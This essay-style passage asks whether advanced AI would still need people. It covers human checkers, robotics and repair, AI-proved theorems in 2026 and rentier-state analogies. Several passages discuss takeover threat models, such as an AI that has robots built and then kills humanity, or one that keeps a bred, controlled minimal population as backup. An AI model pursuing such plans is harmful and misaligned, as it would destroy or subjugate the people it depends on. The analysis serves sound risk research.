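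| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Chatbots and image generators caught on early partly because users can judge the results in seconds. It might take years to find out whether a plan for rebuilding a company's supply chain works. An AI may produce such a plan for almost nothing, which gives the company a strong reason to use it unchecked, especially if others will bear part of the loss when it fails. The economy could end up with a lot of poor output that looks good.

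Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore disagree with Restrepo and conclude that "humans will indeed be missed". They expect people to stay valuable as checkers who also accept liability for AI's work, as judges of what AI should aim for when values conflict, and as specialists in situations nobody has seen before.

They also call each of these roles "precarious". Senior experts learned their trade by doing junior work, and AI is taking over that work. They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. If firms stop training beginners, they will later run out of people who know enough to check an AI's work or judge what it should aim for.

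Existing experts also sell what they know. An attorney who earns $400 an hour by writing lessons for a model is helping to train a replacement. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "codifier's curse". Refusing would do an individual attorney little good, since another would accept the money. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect AI to get better at simulating situations nobody has seen before, which would leave fewer that only people can handle.

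Another AI could do the checking for much less money than a person, but Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that models with similar training share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10 percent of its jobs, and a second AI misses 10 percent of mistakes. If the two fail independently, only 1 percent of jobs contain a mistake that goes unnoticed. If the second has all the same blind spots as the first, it catches nothing and the figure stays at 10 percent. A person who is less accurate overall but makes different mistakes would then be the better checker. This is a good reason to employ people now, but developers could also train the second AI differently.

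The value of a check also depends on how often the work is wrong. If a mistake would cost $1 million and an AI makes one in every 1,000 jobs, a perfect check of one job is worth at most $1,000. If the AI improves to one mistake in 100,000 jobs, the check is worth at most $10, which is less than an expert would charge. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect AI to take on longer and riskier work, which would make each mistake more expensive. Human checking keeps its value only if the cost of each mistake rises at least as fast as the error rate falls.

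Even then, much of this value goes to the people and firms that use AI. They need someone to decide what they want and someone to hold liable if they don't get it. An AI with goals of its own would not need people to choose its aims. A human checker would be useful to it only if that person could catch mistakes that mattered to the AI, and do so better than its other options.

### Chips, power and repairs

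AI's physical dependence on people is much harder to dispute. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on an online forum, argues that AIs that exterminated humans would be "committing mass suicide", because their electricity would soon stop. That would still be true in late 2026, because people do the upkeep, from mining materials to replacing failed parts. In Mohseni's terms, an AI's independence $\theta$ is close to zero over any period longer than its machines can last without repairs.

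An AI that wants to keep running for years therefore has a reason to keep these workers alive, along with the farmers, doctors and teachers who support them, even if it doesn't care about people.

But the AI also has a reason to stop depending on people. One reply to the post points out that Uber needed human drivers to make money and still tried to develop driverless cars. Another suggests that an AI could persuade people to build general-purpose robots, use them to run a factory that makes more robots, and kill everyone once it could manage without them. The first steps would not look suspicious, since many companies already want such robots.

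The post's author accepts that AIs will eventually stop needing people, but expects robotics to take much longer than software. The author hopes that by the time AIs no longer need us, they will be compassionate enough not to harm us, so even this defense of human usefulness ultimately relies on AIs caring about people.

To stop depending on people, an AI would need robots that could do every essential job from the mine to the data center, including repairing other robots. "Lights-out" factories already run without workers, but they are highly controlled environments. If robots could do 99 percent of the work but not the last 1 percent, the AI would still need people, though perhaps not very many.

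The robots would also have to work fast enough to replace themselves. Suppose a robot lasts five years. If making one takes six robot-years of work, including its share of mining, chipmaking and power generation, the robot population shrinks unless people help. If making one takes two robot-years, each robot can replace itself and spend its other three years on other work, such as looking after the AI's data centers.

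The AI would need only one self-sufficient region, and a stock of spare chips would let it manage for a while without a chip factory. Smarter AI could also speed up robotics research. But mines and power stations take time to build however clever the builder is, so people could remain physically necessary for some years after AI had surpassed them at all mental work.

### Would an AI keep people as a backup?

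Even an AI with excellent robots might need people in an emergency. A. Nobody, who writes essays on the risks of AGI, imagines a severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse that knocks out electronics around the world. Human caretakers, who heal by themselves and are good at improvising, would survive it and could restart the machines.

This idea is attractive because people and machines fail for different reasons. A second data center is a poor backup for the first if the same solar flare destroys both. But an AI could also store switched-off robots and chips in shielded vaults deep underground, using several designs in case one had a hidden flaw. Unlike people, these would need no food or housing during the centuries when nothing went wrong. A. Nobody concedes that an AGI "doesn’t truly need humans" and would probably use them only in addition to its own systems.

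So the argument works only if a disaster destroys every reserve the AI could build but leaves people both able and willing to restore the AI. Restoring it would be hard, since people who relied on it for food would first have to feed themselves. The writer A. Nobody expects the AI to make sure people were willing by keeping a minimal population, controlling whether they have children, and raising them to be unable to imagine life without it. This would save some people from extinction, but most people would not choose such a future.

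### Would an AI value different minds?

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes that a sentient superintelligence would preserve other species as insurance against losing qualities it couldn't recreate. Without a biological body, it might never know what it is like to enjoy a meal or feel heartbreak. Van Belle is highly confident in this principle but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it.

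Today's models share blind spots, and people notice things that a group of similar models would all miss. This gives some support to the idea that human perspectives are useful to AI. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts for the sake of argument that varied perspectives would help even a superintelligence, but argues that it could design AI minds that are far more varied than people and cheaper to run. That seems right, because a designer wouldn't be limited to variations on the one kind of brain that all humans share.

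The argument works only if human minds contain something valuable to the AI that no mind it could make would have. Human experience might qualify if it depends on biology. But a superintelligence that wanted biological minds could presumably grow some, and would have little reason to make them human or let them govern themselves.

### Are people too complex to simulate?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that an AI curious about people could keep preserved brains or a digital file. *AI Needs Us?*, another forum post, argues that no record or simulation could replace living people. It gives the example of a pool table, where predicting the balls' positions after nine collisions would require allowing for the gravity of a person standing nearby, and after 56 collisions, for every particle in the universe. Human society is far more complicated, so an AI that wanted to know what people would do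 next might have to observe real people.

The post also appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. If no program shorter than the data describing a person's life can reproduce that data, any simpler model must leave something out.

Both points may be true, but being unpredictable doesn't make something worth keeping. The post assumes that a superintelligence would want to learn as much as possible. A commenter answers that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so the same AI would have a reason to turn people's atoms into computers to do that. The author replies that the AI would rather study complex things like humanity than compute pi. The commenter responds that it could create things far more interesting than anything that merely happens to exist.

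So the AI must want to know about people in particular, and want that more than anything else it could do with the same resources. It must also be interested in the people who actually exist. An AI that only wanted to understand how creatures like us behave could study simulated societies that were realistic without being copies of ours, just as meteorologists learn a great deal about hurricanes from simulated ones that never exactly match a real storm. It would need some real people to check that the simulations were accurate, but another commenter points out that once they were, it could do without us.

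## Mathematicians after AI began proving major theorems

Mathematics is one of the fields where a computer can check an AI's answers, and in 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. That makes the year a good test of what experts still add once AI does their hardest work.

### What AI proved in 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The counterexample came out of work with the AI model Claude Fable.

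In September OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel and messaging each other, found the proof in 88 hours.

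Three more results followed in November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Fields medalist Terence Tao (2026) ranked them by how well people had "digested" them. The best digested was a readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. Alpöge wrote it with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Matei Coiculescu, with a lot of help from AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations in a rougher paper.

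The least understood proof was Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, made with an internal AI model. The generalized hypothesis implies the original Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed. A month earlier, Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle the original hypothesis together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on young mathematicians.

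### Who did each part of the work

People chose the problems, some of them long ago. Erdős offered a cash prize for the unit distance problem. The mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). OpenAI's staff gave their agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. After about 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. This isn't much evidence that AI can't choose problems, since a company showing off a new model will naturally pick famous ones.

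The method behind the Navier–Stokes proof also came largely from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They build a flow in layers, each with finer detail than the last. Tao (2026) explains that the coarser layers amplify the finer ones until the finer ones take over. Infinitely many layers together produce a blowup. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a messy outside force. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and AI supplied that last step. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

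It's hard to know whether the agents needed this earlier work, because they could read a stored copy of the internet and OpenAI describes no run without access to the relevant papers. As in correspondence chess, we lack the experiment that would show what people added.

The unit distance disproof owed less to any one person's method and used existing tools in a fairly straightforward way that nobody had tried. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. She thinks the experts who studied the AI's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. If she is right, the AI succeeded by trying something experts had neglected and didn't need a new idea.

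AI did most of the work of finding the proofs, with varying amounts of human steering. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that a general model solved the unit distance problem without human input. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find a blowup. They later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and share them among the groups. The group that found the proof had received this help. Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

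Checking proofs has changed most. Mathematicians once had to follow a proof line by line, as the nine did in May. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can test every step against the rules of logic. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis exists only in Lean and runs to about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 20 working years just to read it.

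People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. If someone had formalized the Euler problem and forgotten to require a smooth force, Lean would have accepted a proof of what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa already knew. But a specialist can check a statement far more quickly than a proof, so people have much less work to do than before.

In these cases AI was much worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof of his and Alpöge's Euler result "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta. The two spent weeks trying to make it readable. When they released the work early, Buckmaster called one of the papers "AI slop" and apologized for it. Tao said that Buckmaster had explained the key ideas to him by phone, and that this was a refreshing change from AI-based communication.

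The November proof for Navier–Stokes closely combined human and AI work. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily, but Tao says mathematicians had expected the strategy. In this strategy, a computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Human ideas clearly shaped the result, but it is unclear how far the AI would have gotten without Buckmaster and Alpöge.

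Nobody has yet found a practical use for the blowup results. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so engineers will keep using the same equations.

### The dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for most of a year on extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, with help from several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They announced it just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

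Buckmaster says they published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Scientific American reports his account that the company offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result that would acknowledge that its model had solved the problem. He alleges that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He says that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He also asked whether OpenAI's model had access to what he had typed into Codex, and says he doesn't know whether it did.

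OpenAI says it began work on September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. The company says it contacted them to propose a joint announcement. It recognizes that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and says its proofs differ significantly from theirs.

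In its announcement, OpenAI said anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it couldn't rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the slower work that led to it.

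Lean can't resolve the disagreement because, as the mathematician Olga Holtz points out, a verified proof does not establish who deserves credit or whether the discovery was fair (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*). Torres also describes a similar complaint from Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, who believe that another OpenAI proof drew on their conversations with ChatGPT.

The dispute is partly about how much OpenAI's system depended on people. If Buckmaster's suspicion is correct, the system may have needed the unpublished ideas of two mathematicians working on the same problem, but according to OpenAI it needed only published work and a rumor. Even the rumor was useful, because a company has more reason to spend millions of dollars on a problem that it thinks somebody has just solved.

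Whichever account is right, the suspicion alone may lead people to contribute less. DeepTech describes a visitor who discussed an unsolved problem with a research group and agreed to work on it with them without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed them an AI-generated proof. Some young mathematicians now avoid discussing unfinished work or listing future research directions in their papers. If AI builds on ideas that people publish, this secrecy will leave it fewer ideas to build on.

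### Turning a formula into an explanation

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to show what digesting an AI result involves. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point in space using only addition and multiplication. Such a map is locally invertible if different points that start close enough together always end up in different places. The conjecture says every locally invertible polynomial map is also globally invertible, meaning no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place.

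The AI's counterexample sends the point $(p,q,r)$ to the point with these three coordinates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1+pq)^3r+q^2(1+pq)(4+3pq),\\
&q+3p(1+pq)^2r+3pq^2(4+3pq),\\
&2p-3p^2q-p^3r.
\end{aligned}
$$

The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map scales volume near each point, is $-2$ everywhere. A map is locally invertible if this determinant is never zero, so this one is. But it sends three different points to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so it isn't globally invertible.

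This settles the conjecture in three or more dimensions but doesn't show why such a map should exist. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*, Tao says the counterexample looks like a "massive miracle" in this form. For a typical map of this size, about 1,300 terms in the determinant would have to cancel, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients.

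Other mathematicians had already explained the example with advanced geometry. Tao set out to explain it with as little of that as possible, starting from the multiplication of two simple polynomials:

$$L=ax+by,\qquad Q=cx^2+dxy+ey^2.$$

The product of $L$ and $Q$ is a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can be $L$, with the other two making up $Q$. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, so you can't always recover $L$ and $Q$ from it.

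But you can recover $L$ and $Q$ from their product if you already know roughly what they were. When $L$ and $Q$ change slightly, the factors of their product move only slightly, so you can still tell which one came from $L$, as long as $L$ isn't a factor of $Q$. Multiplication is then locally but not globally invertible, which is what a counterexample needs.

One complication is that doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ leaves the product unchanged. Tao prevents this by requiring

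$$a^2e-abd+b^2c=1.$$

The left side is zero whenever $L$ is a factor of $Q$, so the condition excludes that case too. The five coefficients now have four degrees of freedom. To reduce these to three, he considers only products whose $x^2y$ coefficient is 1, so $ad+bc=1$.

The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture is about maps of ordinary three-dimensional space, and the allowed pairs might form a different space. Tao shows by calculation that polynomials can convert each into the other. If $a$ isn't zero, the two equations determine $d$ and $e$ from the other coefficients. If $a$ is zero, they reduce to $b^2c=1$ and $bc=1$, which force $b$ and $c$ to be 1 and leave $d$ and $e$ free. He then finds a single set of coordinates that covers both cases.

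In these coordinates, the three points that the AI's map sends to the same place are just the three ways to split one cubic:

$$x^2y-\tfrac14y^3=y\left(x-\tfrac12y\right)\left(x+\tfrac12y\right).$$

| Point $(p,q,r)$ | $L$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0,\,-\tfrac14)$ | $y$ | $x^2-\tfrac14y^2$ |
| $(1,\,-\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $x-\tfrac12y$ | $xy+\tfrac12y^2$ |
| $(-1,\,\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $-x-\tfrac12y$ | $-xy+\tfrac12y^2$ |

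Someone who has followed this explanation can remember why the counterexample works and try the same idea on other problems without AI. That is a gain in retained ability, though nobody has measured it the way researchers have measured the play of Go professionals. The explanation is incomplete, because Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for the last step. It was also partly joint work, since he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

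The formula Tao was digesting fits on three lines. Mathematicians have had less success with larger proofs so far. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians weren't learning much from the Navier–Stokes proof. Tao had warned of this five days before the announcement, in a post summarized in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). He imagined a company secretly running an enormous search that would technically solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics. This could change with time. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof.

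### What young mathematicians expect

In late October, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9 percent said they had become more likely to stay. About 77 percent felt less motivated to do research, and 10 percent felt more motivated.

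DeepTech reports that more than half of the mathematicians who use AI for research don't like doing so, and that about 17 percent of respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, often because they fear falling behind.

These answers are probably not typical of young mathematicians. The survey began in one department, where students wanted to write to the faculty about AI, and then spread to other universities. People worried about AI may have been more likely to answer it or pass it on. By contrast, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer, many of whom were optimistic. But that was also a small group, and the conversations took place before the Navier–Stokes result.

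The 70 percent figure also doesn't show how far anyone's chances fell. A student who went from 95 percent sure of staying to 90 percent counts the same as one who went from 60 to 10. As Romero quotes it, the question doesn't mention AI, so cuts to research funding could explain some of the answers. The survey also measured expectations, which may change before anyone leaves. Almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and the Riemann proof came later still, so expectations may have become gloomier since.

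More than half of respondents said they would rather leave mathematics if the only work left were digesting AI's proofs. Respondents' most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or enjoying beauty, ahead of solving problems, but many may not believe they can gain that understanding without struggling with the problems themselves. One compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross safely without knowing why it has to be there if you have never touched the rock in the valley below.

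### Who would pay people to understand?

In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) argues that mathematics is "by definition a human practice" and rejects the view that its purpose is to produce true theorems and that funding should therefore go to whatever produces the most. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, similarly say that the aim is to expand human knowledge and understanding, and that only mathematicians can keep mathematics alive as part of human culture. People who want to understand a theorem still have to do that themselves, even if an AI proved it.

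This is right about understanding, but not necessarily about explanation. An AI could write an account as clear as Tao's, and some of the young mathematicians expect it to. People would still have to do the understanding themselves, but they might not need other people's help. They also might not be paid for it, just as most people who play chess for love of the game do so at their own expense.

One survey respondent imagined a university choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI for a professor. The AI costs far less, but the university should compare a professor who has both with a professor who has only the AI. The postdoc may be worth the extra cost if they find better questions or notice that a formal statement is wrong, though that cost becomes harder to justify as AI improves at those jobs too.

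Funding was shrinking even before AI threatened mathematicians' work. Fortune (2026) reports that US federal funding for mathematics research has fallen by roughly 72 percent under the Trump administration's cuts, and that PhD admissions at top research universities are down 15 percent. In October, though, the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to check AI-assisted results. A commenter on Tao's blog estimated that this would pay for a few dozen two-year postdocs. The same amount would pay for only a few computing efforts on the scale of the Navier–Stokes proof.

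Etingof and Gerovitch admit that AI may eventually become better than people even at choosing questions. They still expect jobs to survive, partly because many donations to universities can be spent only on mathematics and because students will want human teachers. Teaching is the stronger reason, since students need to learn mathematics even if AI proves the theorems. They point out that good online lectures have been available for years without replacing university classes. But a department that needs people only to teach has less reason to pay them for research, which is the work most of these students hoped to do.

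## Oil states and the claim that people must stay needed to be treated well

A university that no longer needs people to prove theorems can stop paying them to do it. Similarly, some writers fear that if governments and companies could get everything they want from AI, they might have little reason to run schools and hospitals for the population or to respect people's rights.

### The argument in five premises

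Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a government that lives on income from AI to one that lives on income from oil. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society bit by bit, without any AI seizing power. Both works rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Governments and companies treat ordinary people well largely because they gain from it, through people's work, taxes and military service.
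2. AI will be able to provide the same things more cheaply.
3. Competition will push governments and companies to use AI, even if they would rather rely on people.
4. They will then gain little from educating people, paying them or giving them a say.
5. Without that gain, goodwill, elections and law will not protect people for long.

Suppose schooling a child costs a government $150,000 and adds $250,000 to the taxes the child will later pay. A government that cared only about revenue would pay for the schooling. If AI takes over most well-paid work and the extra taxes fall to $50,000, a government will pay only if it cares about the children or fears their parents.

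Drago and Laine also give a military example. Bronze made effective weapons but was so scarce that rulers could arm only a small elite, who fought from chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies. Once rulers needed ordinary men as infantry, power spread out and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this by letting a ruler fight without many soldiers.

Drago and Laine think incentives are only part of why people are treated well. They also credit the moral and political changes that began with the Enlightenment, and the wealth and technology that made it affordable to help the poor. They expect AI to add to the wealth and to have a complicated effect on morals, but they worry that it will remove the incentives.

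The two works disagree about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly imagine that the people running governments and companies stay in control, at least for a while, but stop caring about everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the powerful could lose control, because anyone who insists on making decisions personally will fall behind rivals who let AI decide. A law that gave everyone a share of AI profits would do much to solve the first problem. It would help much less with the second, since people could be rich for a time in an economy they no longer directed.

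They also disagree about how much anyone can do. Drago and Laine set out a long list of technologies and policies, while Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Both assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. If progress stopped before AI could do most work, the second premise would fail and people would keep much of their bargaining power.

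### How oil can free a government from its citizens

Several governments have relied on oil for most of their income, as future governments might rely on AI. Political scientists call them rentier states. An oil field needs a lot of equipment but few workers, and much of the profit usually goes to the government, so the ruler can pay for an army and a palace without asking citizens for much.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes three ways oil revenue might keep a country from becoming democratic. The government can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it uses their money. It can also use the revenue to stop independent groups from forming. Or it can spend more on soldiers and police to suppress the demand for democracy.

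The remaining explanation is that a country can get rich from oil without educating its people and moving them into specialized jobs. Most countries get rich by doing both, which makes workers harder to replace and gives them bargaining power. This explanation is the closest parallel to AI, which could also make a country rich without making its people more valuable to employers.

### Whether oil makes countries less democratic

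Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) and related the score to the country's situation five years earlier:

$$\text{score}_t = a + b_1\,\text{oil}_{t-5} + b_2\,\text{minerals}_{t-5} + b_3\log(\text{income}_{t-5}) + b_4\,\text{score}_{t-5} + \text{controls}$$

Here "oil" is the value of oil, gas and coal exports as a percentage of the economy, and "minerals" is the same measure for ores and metals. The controls include the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the year.

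The estimate for $b_1$ is about –0.035. A country whose fuel exports equal 45 percent of its economy, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in the mid-1990s, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower than it would without those exports. An increase in oil wealth of one standard deviation, a more typical difference, lowers the score by 0.49.

Oil does more harm in poor countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. The country loses 0.93 points if income was $800 per person before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000, partly because the oil adds proportionally less to a richer economy.

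Countries that export a lot of food or other crops are no less democratic than others, and food exporters may be slightly more so. Farming employs far more people than oil for the same value of exports, and most farm income goes to private owners instead of the government. We would expect this if rulers treat people better when they need them.

But the evidence on taxes is weaker. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead. He quotes the scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

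A bigger problem, which Ross reports in a footnote, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times. His main result therefore depends largely on differences between countries, and oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Adding a single variable for the Arabian Peninsula, for example, cuts the estimated effect by about 60 percent.

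Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based a rival 2011 study on this objection. They collected data going back to 1800, including the share of government revenue that came from natural resources, and tested whether countries became more authoritarian as they came to depend on those resources. Oil might also keep an existing dictatorship in power, which would look like no change in the data, so they compared resource-rich countries with neighbors that had few resources. They found no long-run harm to democracy, and in many of their tests resource dependence was linked to slightly more democracy.

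Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. Using mostly the same data and methods, they found that oil had a negative effect on democracy after about 1980. Later researchers have disagreed about whether this finding holds up. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that in Latin America, by contrast, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

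So oil may well have helped some dictators since the 1970s, but it doesn't reliably turn a country into a dictatorship. This counts against the fifth premise, because it suggests that other things can protect people when a government has less financial reason to care about them.

These studies also measure democracy, which isn't the same as being treated well. A dictator can build excellent hospitals.

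### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea fits the argument best. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares it with Oman. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

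Both rulers had plenty of oil money and neither faced a free election, so oil wealth and elections can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had good reason to buy the public's support.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. A ruler who gives in to a threat can go back to repression once the threat has passed, and AI could prevent new threats by identifying the organizers early. Cheap armed drones could also make an uprising hopeless. These are good reasons to think fear of revolt would protect people less than it did in Oman.

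Norway is the best example of a country that avoided the curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country is near the top of international rankings of living standards. The main explanation is that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, with capable officials, working courts and an active press. A study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

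This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway hasn't faced the situation that AI could create. Its government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, so it still depends on Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75 percent, but it still needs people as soldiers and officials. Both governments also know that oil will run out or lose its value, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. Advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials as well as the taxpayers, and it wouldn't run out.

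Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. If taxes on AI companies and the firms that use them grew until government revenue looked like that of an oil state, that would be a sign that the curse was beginning.

### Pensioners, children and disabled people

An obvious objection is that rich countries already support many people whose work nobody needs. Governments spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, and on disabled people, some of whom have never been able to work.

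The usual reply is that these people have protectors whom the government needs. Children have parents and will one day be workers. Pensioners have working sons and daughters, and today's workers expect to need pensions later. A government that abandoned any of these groups would anger the people it relied on.

The Nazi murder of disabled people supports the reply. The Nazi government described disabled people in its propaganda as a burden on the state, and in 1940 and 1941 it gassed more than 70,000 of them. Hitler halted the program after relatives and church leaders protested, at a time when he needed public support for the war, but doctors went on killing patients by other means until 1945. Usefulness to the state gave the victims only a little protection, all of it through their relatives.

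But this doesn't explain all support for pensioners and disabled people. Many voters support disabled strangers because they think it's right, and would do so even if no worker threatened to strike over it. Pensioners also vote in large numbers, and their votes count as much as an engineer's. These groups show that people can live well and have rights without being useful to anyone powerful.

We can't infer from how people who can't work are treated today that everyone would be treated well if nobody's work were needed. Today a majority of adults could bring the economy to a halt by staying home, and the minority who can't work live under laws that this majority helps to enforce. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human work.

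Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work but have far fewer rights than citizens, many of whom could stop working without much effect on the economy. Employers need foreign workers as a group, but they can replace any one of them, and the government can deport those who cause trouble. Slave owners depended even more on the people they enslaved. People can get something in return for their work only if they can withhold it and doing so would hurt those who depend on it. The first premise should therefore be about bargaining power, of which usefulness is only one part.

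### Building tools instead of replacements

If the argument is even partly right, one response is to keep governments and companies dependent on people. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would do this by limiting what companies may build. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. A tool with only one or two of these, such as a program that excels at designing drugs but can't do anything else, would still need someone to decide how to use it.

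He proposes legal limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, with some of them built into the chips. Companies would also be strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, while makers of safer tools would get legal protection.

AI companies and their investors would bear much of the loss, because they hope to capture a large part of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. Everyone else would lose any inventions that only the forbidden systems could have produced. Aguirre argues that tools could provide most of the benefits people want, including better medicine and faster science, but this is hard to know in advance.

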